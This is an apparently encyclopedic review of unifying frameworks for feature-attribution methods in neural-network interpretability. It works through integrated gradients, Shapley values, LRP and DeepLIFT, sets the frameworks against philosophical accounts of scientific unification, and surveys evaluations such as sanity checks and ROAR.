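# Unifying frameworks in interpretability research: progress or relabelling?

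## What a unifying framework claims, and what would count as progress

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. One large group of methods, called feature attribution, assigns each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its contribution to one output. Other methods break the model's internal activity into parts. Researchers developed most of these methods separately, from different starting points. Since 2016, researchers have also been showing that several existing methods are instances of one general scheme. Such a scheme, called a unifying framework, leaves some choices open, and each of the known methods results from a particular set of choices.

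Some researchers see unifying frameworks as the way a young field turns a collection of techniques into a science. Others see them as relabelling, meaning that they unify existing work without yielding any new method, prediction, correction or evaluation.

### One prediction, several attributions

A small example shows why there was anything to unify. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a model that outputs the product of its two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and ask how much of its output at $(1,1)$, which is 1, belongs to each feature.

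A contribution is measured against a reference input called the baseline, often all zeros or the average of the data. With the baseline $(0,0)$ the output is 0, so the difference to divide among the features is 1.

There are two broad ways to compute attribution scores. Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. Setting $x_1$ back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so feature 1 gets a score of 1, and feature 2 gets the same score by the same reasoning. Gradient methods use derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. At $(1,1)$ both derivatives equal 1, and multiplying each by the feature's distance from the baseline gives $(1,1)$ again. Either way, the scores sum to 2, but the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline. This violates completeness, which requires the scores to sum to that difference.

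Each family has a method that fixes this. In the gradient family, integrated gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from baseline to input. At the point $(\alpha,\alpha)$ each partial derivative is $\alpha$, which averages to ½, so the attribution is $(½,½)$. In the perturbation family, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. Feature 1 contributes 0 if added first and 1 if added second, so its average is also ½.

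If the baseline is instead $(1,0)$, integrated gradients gives $(0,1)$, because only the second feature changes along the path. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two answers differ because they use different baselines, and neither is a mistake. If the two features are always equal in the data, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ never occur, so a perturbation method that relies on them runs the model on impossible cases. One could instead fill in the missing feature from the known one, but then $x_1=1$ alone determines that the output is 1. This changes the value function, the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are treated as known.

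Sarpong and Commey count five such choices behind the attribution methods they survey: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution a method draws its perturbed inputs from, and the conservation rule some methods use to split a quantity as they pass it back through a network's layers. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

### Four claims that share a name

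Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agreed on the product, with baseline $(0,0)$, but they differ on $f=x_1^2x_2$ at the same input and baseline. The Shapley value is still $(½,½)$, since either feature alone produces nothing. Integrated gradients gives $(⅔,⅓)$, because the derivative for feature 1 along the line is $2\alpha^2$, which averages to ⅔. The earlier agreement was a coincidence of the example, so when someone claims a unification, it matters exactly what they have shown. The word can mean at least four things.

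A reduction is a proof that two independently defined methods give the same output under stated conditions. Suppose the model is linear, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, with baseline $x'$. Then resetting one feature to its baseline value, gradient times distance, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give feature $i$ the score $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. The theorem is true, but almost none of the models that people need a method to explain are linear. Sarpong and Commey describe a stronger case, in which the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing a cost among several sources is written for a differentiable function and a baseline. Its formula is then exactly that of integrated gradients, even if the function is not linear.

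A reformulation is equivalent to the original by construction. For example, if $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their values and the rest are set to the baseline, then the drop in output from resetting feature $i$ is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, where $N$ is the set of all features. This equation follows from the definition of $v$, so it needs no proof, though the new notation may turn out to be convenient.

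A method is a special case of a general formula if fixing the formula's free choices produces that method. For example, averaging gradients along a path from baseline to input gives integrated gradients when the path is a straight line. How informative this is depends on how broad the general formula is.

Finally, some relations between methods are approximations that hold only under certain conditions. In the product example, if the baseline is $(1,1)$ and the input is $(1+h,1+h)$, gradient times distance, with the gradient taken at the baseline, gives each feature a score of $h$. Integrated gradients gives $h+h^2/2$. For $h=0.1$ the scores are 0.1 and 0.105, close enough for most purposes. For $h=1$ they are 1 and 1.5. Sarpong and Commey list a similar relation for DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's internal activity on the input with its activity on the baseline. One version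 of DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients as the input increments shrink, but this does not justify substituting one for the other at ordinary distances.

### What philosophers expect of a unification

The question of what a unification is worth predates machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* (2000) describes three tests that Whewell, a nineteenth-century polymath, thought a theory must pass. It should predict phenomena not yet observed, explain facts of a different kind from those that suggested it (which Whewell called consilience), and grow more coherent as it extends to new cases, without special adjustments for each one. He took Newton's theory of gravitation as his model. It was inferred from the way the sun, moon and planets disturb one another's motion, but it also explained the slow precession of the equinoxes and applied to the tides with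 no new assumptions. Coko calls the reasoning behind consilience a no-coincidence argument, because it would be odd for a false hypothesis to fit several classes of fact, especially facts that played no part in forming it.

Imre Lakatos made a similar demand of research programmes. He called a programme progressive if its successive changes predict novel facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, a page on a 1973 talk by Lakatos, mentions two of his examples: the return of Halley's comet and the bending of light rays by gravity.

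A different tradition ties unification to explanation itself. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science improves understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must simply accept. The kinetic theory of gases derives Boyle's law, Graham's law of diffusion and the heat capacities of gases from the mechanics of molecules, so one brute fact replaces three. Friedman thought that if the theory had derived only Boyle's law, it would have just replaced one brute fact with another. His account also rules out joining the laws with "and" and counting the result as one law, because a conjunction reduces nothing if its parts can be accepted on separate grounds.

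Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, developed a rival version, which counts patterns of argument instead of laws. The best system of beliefs derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, and the patterns must be stringent, meaning that they tightly restrict what can go into them. (He had earlier criticised Friedman's version; Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, think that a modification meets the objection, though they add a criticism of their own.)

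Neither version persuaded most philosophers. Bangu (2016), in *Scientific explanation and understanding*, tried to revive the unificationist account of explanation but wrote that the consensus seemed to favour causal accounts. The most relevant objection here comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, which separates three achievements. Linnaeus gave biology a common classification. Lagrange and Hamilton gave physics a common formalism. Newton showed that a planet's orbit and a falling stone have a common cause, and only this third achievement looks like an explanation. Lagrange's equations describe both a system of gravitating masses and an electric circuit, but that does not unify gravity with electricity. Morrison, in *Unifying Scientific Theories*, argued more generally from case studies in physics and biology that what makes a unification possible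 is often not what explains why phenomena behave as they do.

Attribution frameworks superficially resemble Lagrange's kind of unification, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. Attribution methods are themselves formulas, whereas gravity and electricity are things in the world that a formalism describes. If two formulas always give the same output, they are really one method, and Friedman's count has gone down. This doesn't show that the method is faithful, in the sense of matching what the model actually computes.

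Recent philosophers of interpretability do treat unification as a virtue, but of a different thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define the unification of an explanation $E$ as

$$\mathrm{Unif}(E)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(x\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a set of observations $x_1,x_2,\dots$ and the average runs over what one would expect to see if $E$ were true. The score measures how far $E$ ties observations together. Suppose two coins always land the same way, heads or tails equally often. Two heads then have probability ½, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives ¼. The ratio is 2, or one bit. An explanation that treats the coins as independent scores zero.

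By this standard, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods neglect unification. Researchers who trace circuits, the sets of internal parts that carry out a task, mostly study them one at a time and pay little attention to how they relate. They see a better sign in the induction head, a component that continues patterns from earlier in a text and that models seem to reuse across many tasks. This is Newton's kind of unification, because one mechanism underlies many behaviours. A proof that six attribution formulas share a form unifies researchers' tools but doesn't show how the model's behaviours are related.

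These philosophers do not treat compression as enough, even for explanations of models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, remark that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and reject the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the true one. The paper argues that a division of a network should be judged by whether it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different divisions.

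### When a scheme can include anything

Kitcher noticed a problem with his own theory. Any good argument pattern can be replaced with the pattern "$\alpha$, therefore $\alpha$" and an instruction to insert only the original pattern's conclusions. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is no less stringent, but every fact now explains itself. Kitcher called this spurious unification and proposed rejecting any pattern that would derive every sentence if its instructions were loosened. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, showed that this rule fails. The pattern "$\alpha$ is bigger than the moon, therefore $\alpha$ is bigger than the moon" is just as empty, but it passes because it can never yield every sentence. Gijsbers concluded that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation.

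The same trick works on attribution methods. With two features, let $d_0$ be what feature 1 adds when it joins first and $d_1$ what it adds when it joins second. Consider the scheme

$$\phi_1=a\,d_0+b\,d_1,$$

with free weights $a$ and $b$. Setting both to ½ gives the Shapley value. Does the scheme also include integrated gradients? If the weights may vary with the model and the input, certainly. For $x_1^2x_2$ we have $d_0=0$ and $d_1=1$, so $b=⅔$ reproduces the right score. But $b=17$ is allowed too, and a program that prints random numbers is as good a member of the family as any. The scheme rules out almost nothing except giving credit to a feature that adds nothing in either order.

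Suppose instead that a method must use the same $a$ and $b$ for every model. On the model $x_1+x_2$, at input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives feature 1 a score of 1, so $a+b=1$. On the product $x_1x_2$ it gives ½, so $b=½$ and therefore $a=½$. With these weights, the scheme predicts ½ for $x_1^2x_2$, but integrated gradients gives ⅔. Integrated gradients therefore does not belong to the stricter family. This result is more informative than its membership in the looser family, which was guaranteed.

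One remedy is to count each free choice against a framework. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, whose theory Gijsbers also reviews, give a body of knowledge credit for each fact it absorbs and a penalty for each hypothesis it adds, so adding a hypothesis that covers only one fact results in a net loss. The equivalent in interpretability would be a framework that needs another free choice for each method it has to fit.

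### Five tests

The number of methods that fit a scheme is therefore weak evidence of its worth. Better evidence is what the scheme led people to do or discover that they had not built into it at the start. This principle comes from Whewell and Lakatos, and applying it to interpretability frameworks gives five tests.

1. *A new method that people use.* A scheme with three choices of four options each has 64 combinations, most of which nobody has tried. Filling an empty slot is cheap, so a new method counts only if researchers or practitioners other than its inventors take it up.
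2. *A new prediction or impossibility result that is confirmed.* This is Lakatos's demand almost unchanged. An experiment confirms an empirical prediction; for a theorem about what no method can do, a correct proof is enough.
3. *An error exposed in an existing method.* Writing a method in a general form can bring out a choice that its users had not noticed. With an all-zero baseline, for instance, integrated gradients gives no credit to any feature whose value is zero, whatever the model does with it, because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline.
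4. *A stronger evaluation.* If two methods differ in both baseline and path, a contest between them cannot show which difference mattered. A framework passes if it lets researchers vary one choice at a time, or otherwise tell apart methods that earlier evaluations could not.
5. *The transfer of a result from one area to another.* This is the nearest thing to consilience. Once someone has matched integrated gradients to the Aumann–Shapley rule, theorems about cost-sharing carry over wherever their assumptions hold.

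In each case the gain has to be new, and it has to result at least partly from the framework. The second condition is harder to judge, because nobody can know for certain what would have been found without the framework. But it is possible to check whether the argument for the new result uses the framework or whether the framework appears only in the introduction. Reductions have an advantage in transferring results because they establish an equality that was in doubt. A reformulation can still pass any of the tests if the new notation leads someone to see something that was hard to see in the old one.

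### If a framework fails all five

Such a framework may still be worth having. A student can learn five choices faster than several dozen methods. A programmer can write one piece of software with options instead of many incompatible packages, and then change a baseline without accidentally changing anything else. Users need this kind of help. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey propose a common notation and a ten-item checklist of assumptions for authors to report. Whewell could also be cited in support, since he held that discovery often consists in bringing the right concept to facts already known, as Kepler did when he applied the ellipse to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars.

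But Kepler's ellipse also predicted positions of Mars that nobody had observed, so it passes the prediction test and is not just a tidier description. The opponents' stronger complaint is that shared notation can hide differences that matter. Two analysts may both report "the Shapley value" of a feature and give different numbers, because the formula does not specify the value function. An economical description may also reveal little about causes. In psychometrics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, all $n(n-1)/2$ correlations among $n$ intelligence tests can follow from each test's link to one common factor, but it is doubtful that this alone reveals anything about what causes performance on the tests. Some practical benefits also don't require a unifying framework. An editor can require authors to state their baseline without accepting that all attribution methods are forms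 of one method.

The defenders seem right that a framework that only consolidates existing work helps its users, but the opponents also seem right that it adds no new scientific findings. It is fair to value such a framework as we would a good textbook, as long as nobody presents it as a discovery. Its benefits can also be measured. For example, if a reporting checklist works, more papers should state their baselines after it appears than before.

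## 2016–2020: Gradient-based explanations prove to be closely related

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers published several methods for explaining one output of a neural network by passing numbers backwards through its layers. The methods had different formulas and motivations, but their heatmaps often looked alike, and a few short proofs showed why.

The networks in question work in layers. Unit $j$ adds up the values $x_i$ of the units below it, each multiplied by a weight, then adds a constant called the bias and applies a nonlinear function $f$:

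$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j,\qquad x_j=f(z_j).$$

In image classifiers, $f$ is usually the ReLU, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation finds how the output $S(x)$ changes with an input by applying the chain rule backward from the output, multiplying by a weight $w_{ji}$ and a derivative $f'(z_j)$ at each layer.

### Four methods

Gradient × Input is gradient times distance with an all-zero baseline, so $R_i=x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$. Written as a formula, integrated gradients with baseline $\bar x$ is

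$$R_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, has no derivatives in its definition. It treats the output as a quantity, called relevance, to hand back to the inputs. The output unit starts with relevance $S(x)$, and each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. In the variant called ε-LRP,

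$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,r_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a baseline. The network runs once on the input and once on the baseline, and bars mark the values from the baseline run. The output unit starts with $S(x)-S(\bar x)$, and under the version known as the Rescale rule,

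$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}(x_i-\bar x_i)}{z_j-\bar z_j}\,r_j.$$

(Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, read DeepLIFT differently, as an approximation to Shapley values.)

### A cancellation noticed twice in 2016

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, an early description of DeepLIFT, proved that LRP often reduces to Gradient × Input. Suppose unit $i$ feeds unit $j$, which feeds the output unit $k$. Along this path LRP passes back

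$$\frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\cdot\frac{w_{kj}x_j}{z_k}\cdot r_k.$$

If $j$ is an active ReLU, then $x_j=z_j$ and the two cancel. The relevance $r_k$ is the output, so it cancels with $z_k$. This leaves $x_i w_{ji}w_{kj}$, the input times the derivative along the path. If $j$ is inactive, $x_j=0$ and neither method passes anything back. The same happens at every layer, however deep the network. The proof requires ReLU-like units, biases counted in the denominator, and an $\epsilon$ that shrinks to zero.

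In an appendix to *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved the same for networks of ReLUs and max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values. Multiplying by the image makes a heatmap blank wherever the image is zero, so the crisp heatmaps that LRP's basic rule gives for handwritten digits are partly copies of the digits. Kindermans and colleagues therefore expected noise to make the heatmaps worse. In their experiments it did, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable.

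### One chain rule with a replaceable part

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, turned these observations into a framework. The derivative of unit $c$ with respect to unit $i$ is a sum over all the paths $P_{ic}$ between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights and of the derivatives $f'(z)$ it passes through. Ancona and colleagues replaced $f'$ with a function $g$ that they were free to choose:

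$$\frac{\partial^g x_c}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{p\in P_{ic}}\Big(\prod w_p\prod g(z)_p\Big).$$

With $g=f'$ this is the ordinary derivative. Their Proposition 1 states that ε-LRP is the input times this modified derivative, with $g=f(z)/z$, when $\epsilon$ is negligible. Proposition 2 states that DeepLIFT (Rescale) is the distance from the baseline times the modified derivative, with $g=(f(z)-f(\bar z))/(z-\bar z)$. These propositions reformulate the two methods without reducing one to the other. The proof of Proposition 1 uses induction from the output layer down, and the proof of Proposition 2 shows that the multipliers DeepLIFT computes at each step equal the factors in the modified chain rule. Both rely on replacing the derivative in backpropagation with a ratio. In the LRP product above, for example, $x_j/z_j$, which is $f(z_j)/z_j$, appears where backpropagation would have $f'(z_j)$.

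| Method | Score of feature $i$ | Factor at each nonlinearity | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$ | $f'(z)$ | (3, 1) |
| ε-LRP | $x_i\,\partial^g S/\partial x_i$ | $f(z)/z$ | (3, 1) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $(x_i-\bar x_i)\,\partial^g S/\partial x_i$ | $(f(z)-f(\bar z))/(z-\bar z)$ | (2.25, 0.75) |
| Integrated gradients | $(x_i-\bar x_i)\times$ average of $\partial S/\partial x_i$ | $f'(z)$ at each point of the line | (2.25, 0.75) |

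The example in the last column is a single unit, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z=x_1+x_2-1$, at the input $(3,1)$ with an all-zero baseline. At this input $z=3$, so the unit is on and $y=3$. Both derivatives are 1, so Gradient × Input gives $(3,1)$. The LRP ratio is $3/3=1$, so ε-LRP gives the same scores. At the baseline, $z=-1$ and the unit outputs 0, so the DeepLIFT ratio is $(3-0)/(3+1)=3/4$ and the scores are $(2.25,0.75)$. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as DeepLIFT. At the point $(3\alpha,\alpha)$ on the line from the baseline to the input, $z=4\alpha-1$, so the unit is off for the first quarter of the line and each derivative averages $3/4$.

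The scores $(3,1)$ sum to 4, but the output is 3. In ε-LRP, the difference is the bias's share, $-1$, which the method assigns to no input. The other two methods satisfy completeness. Without the $-1$ in the formula, the output is 4 and all four methods give $(3,1)$.

Proposition 3 gives conditions that guarantee such agreement. If all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input, because $f(z)/z$ then equals $f'(z)$. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that this is the 2016 result. If the network has no biases and $f(0)=0$, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, because every unit is then 0 on the baseline. A ReLU network without biases meets both conditions, and integrated gradients gives the same scores there too, because scaling the input by a positive number scales every unit's value by the same number. No unit therefore switches on or off along the line from zero to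 the input, and the derivative stays constant.

Real networks have biases, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can then differ if there is more than one layer, because the chain rule does not hold for averages. Take $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ and $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(h+x_2-1)$ at $(2,1)$, where $h=y=1$. The DeepLIFT ratio is ½ at each unit. Feature 1 passes through both units and gets $2\cdot½\cdot½=½$, and feature 2 also gets ½. For integrated gradients, the top unit is off until two thirds of the way along the line, after which both derivatives are 1, so the scores are $(⅔,⅓)$. Ancona and colleagues therefore describe DeepLIFT as an approximation of integrated gradients. It takes less computation, because integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every point along the line.

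The framework also made ε-LRP easier to implement. Neural network libraries apply the chain rule automatically, so a programmer can get ε-LRP by overriding the derivative of the activation function. Ancona and colleagues did this in five lines of code.

### Where the equivalences stop

A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input $z$ is zero, but a sigmoid unit, $f(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, outputs ½. The sigmoid's ratio $f(z)/z$ therefore grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. At $z=0.01$ it is about 50, while the derivative is about ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that on digit classifiers with sigmoid units, or with the similar softplus units, ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels and gave no meaningful picture. They suspected these large ratios were the cause.

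The modified chain rule is also unsuitable for networks that multiply units together, such as LSTMs, recurrent networks in which some units act as gates on others. Ancona and colleagues give the example $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(3,1)$ the two factors are 2 and 1, so $h=2$. The DeepLIFT ratios are ⅔ for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so feature 1 gets $3\cdot⅔\cdot1=2$ and feature 2 gets $1\cdot1\cdot2=2$. These sum to 4, twice the output, although DeepLIFT was meant to satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients gives $(4/3,2/3)$, which sums to 2.

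This failure is specific to the unified formula. Shrikumar and colleagues had already given DeepLIFT a rule for products in 2016, which splits the joint effect of two factors equally between them. In this example, the rule halves both scores to $(1,1)$ and restores completeness. The framework can't include this rule because it only lets $g$ change the derivative of an activation function, and the rule changes the derivative of a product.

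### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues argued that when the methods disagree, they may be measuring different things. They compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which resets one feature at a time to zero, on an image of a handwritten zero. Deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting those that integrated gradients ranked highest changed it more. Occlusion seemed better at finding pixels that matter alone, and integrated gradients at finding pixels that matter together.

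To test this systematically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-$n$. A method has this property if, for every set of $n$ features, their scores sum to the change in output when all $n$ features are set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

According to Proposition 4, the methods satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they all agree. For example, take the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(3,1)$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3, so no pair of scores can match all three changes. The obstacle is the interaction between features, and the proof has a small gap because it assumes that every nonlinear model has two features that interact.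 In $x_1^2+x_2^2$ no features interact, and both occlusion and integrated gradients satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$, although Gradient × Input does not.

No method can be perfect on most networks, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each came. For values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random subsets of $n$ features from each input and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output. They averaged this over about 1,000 samples per dataset. They tested digit classifiers with four different activation functions, a small network for the CIFAR-10 image set, the larger Inception V3 network for photographs, and two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

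Occlusion did best for the smallest sets and got steadily worse as $n$ grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored almost the same everywhere except on the LSTM. On one very shallow film-review network, all the methods agreed and their correlations were near 1 for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues concluded that this network was nearly linear, so each word contributed independently of its context. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect.

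Other researchers adopted the measure. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used it to compare attribution methods, but also pointed out a weakness, which is that the output may change only because the network never saw such altered images in training.

### Two tests from outside the framework

The results that most weakened confidence in heatmaps came from researchers who were not trying to unify methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heatmap that explains a model should change when the model does. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down. In another they trained a copy of the network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They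 then compared the old and new heatmaps using rank correlation and visual similarity measures.

The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Ancona and colleagues had left Guided Backpropagation out of their framework because it was designed only for ReLU networks, so their equivalence results did not predict this failure.

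With Gradient × Input and integrated gradients, a bird's outline stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once. To explain the outline, they used the equivalences between methods, treating ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as approximations of the input times the gradient. They then multiplied an image by random numbers in place of the gradient, and the image's structure still dominated the product. This one experiment explained the lingering outlines in the whole group of methods, much as Kindermans and colleagues had explained the crisp digits.

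*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the highlighted pixels carry information. Its method, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with an average colour, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall sharply. Retraining matters because the original network can fail on altered images just because they differ from its training data. With 90% of pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but a retrained one reached 63.53%.

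On ROAR, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two other methods did far better. Both compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squares of those gradients and the other takes their variance. Researchers adopted ROAR widely, although *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it favours blurry maps.

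### Why many heatmaps ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most methods that modify backpropagation, including Guided Backpropagation, gave nearly the same heatmap regardless of the parameters in the later layers. For many of them, this happens because the method multiplies a chain of non-negative matrices, and the product tends toward a rank-one matrix as the chain gets longer.

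In a ReLU network, the gradient of class $k$'s output is a product of matrices,

$$W_1^TM_1\,W_2^TM_2\cdots W_n^TM_n\,v_k,$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $M_l$ marks which units are on, and $v_k$ selects the class. Many modified methods replace these with other matrices. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and a common variant of LRP all use what is known as the $z^+$ rule. A unit passes its relevance down only to units that contributed positively, so every entry of the new matrices is zero or positive.

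Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the sequence, a product of such matrices tends to a rank-1 matrix as it gets longer. A rank-1 matrix has the form $C=c\gamma^T$, so $Cv=(\gamma^Tv)\,c$ points along the same line for every $v$. The class and the last layers enter only through $v$, so they can change the heatmap's scale and sometimes flip its sign, but they can't change its pattern. The change in scale makes no difference because users normalise heatmaps.

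Convergence can be quick. Suppose each layer multiplies by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and let the vector at the top be $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". One layer down the vectors are $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$. After three layers they are $(0.504,0.496)$ and $(0.496,0.504)$, and hardly anything of the class is left.

To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues passed two random vectors back from a late layer and computed the cosine similarity between them at each layer, where 1 means the same direction. On the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for most modified methods. The same methods gave almost identical heatmaps for the correct class and a random one. For one picture of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

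The main exceptions were LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT. For LRP, Sixt and colleagues relied on the earlier proofs that the basic rule equals Gradient × Input in these networks, and the gradient does not converge in this way. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each feed into the other at every linear layer. To test whether this mixing prevented convergence, Sixt and colleagues built a version of DeepLIFT without it, and that version converged.

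The theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, which applies a ReLU in the backward pass and so is not a product of fixed matrices. For PatternAttribution, another of the failing methods, Sixt and colleagues had mainly empirical evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation that includes Guided Backpropagation and needs milder assumptions. A replication of the sanity checks, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), fits the pattern, since the maps from DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified changed when weights were randomised. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised.

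Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended some of the methods that had failed. They covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured how well each heatmap predicted the effect. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients. They argued that noisy heatmaps do well on the randomisation test because two unrelated noisy maps always look different. They also argued that if the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the upper layers cannot make it matter, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after the upper layers are randomised.

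These are good reasons not to rank methods by the sanity checks, but they don't explain why a cat and a dog get the same heatmap from an unaltered network. The two sets of results are probably compatible. Sixt and colleagues noted that images in the standard datasets usually contain one kind of object. On such images, a heatmap that highlights the object regardless of class can do well in an occlusion test without explaining why the network predicted one class rather than another.

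### What later researchers built

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, generalised the link to Gradient × Input, citing Ancona and colleagues as their model. They considered any attribution method $\phi$ with three properties. It is complete, it gives zero to features that never affect the model, and it is linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The first two properties settle the scores of any model that depends on a single feature. Linearity then settles the scores of every linear model. Expanding a smooth model $f$ around a point $x_0$ therefore gives

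$$\phi(x,f)=\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-\bar x)+\phi(x,R_{x_0}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $R_{x_0}$ is the part of $f$ that the linear approximation misses. With $x_0=x$ and a zero baseline, the first term is Gradient × Input.

How informative this result is depends on the size of the remainder. In the earlier example of the product $x_1x_2$, Gradient × Input gave $(1,1)$ and integrated gradients gave $(½,½)$, so the remainder is as large as the integrated gradients scores themselves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the remainder is at most $L_x\,d\,M/2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L_x$ limits how far the scores can move when the model's outputs change slightly.

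This bound does not apply to integrated gradients, which has no finite $L_x$. The function $\epsilon\sin((x_1-x_2)/\epsilon^2)$ never exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, but at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives its features the scores $1/\epsilon$ and $-1/\epsilon$. The bound is also uninformative for ReLU networks, whose kinks have infinite curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network first, but $M$ grows as the smoothed network gets closer to the original. The decomposition is sound, but it does not show that all such methods are close to Gradient × Input in practice.

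Taimeskhanov and Garreau concluded that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They kept only linearity and built attributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With one choice of scores for these functions, each feature's score is the model's average output when the other features vary freely, which statisticians already knew as partial dependence.

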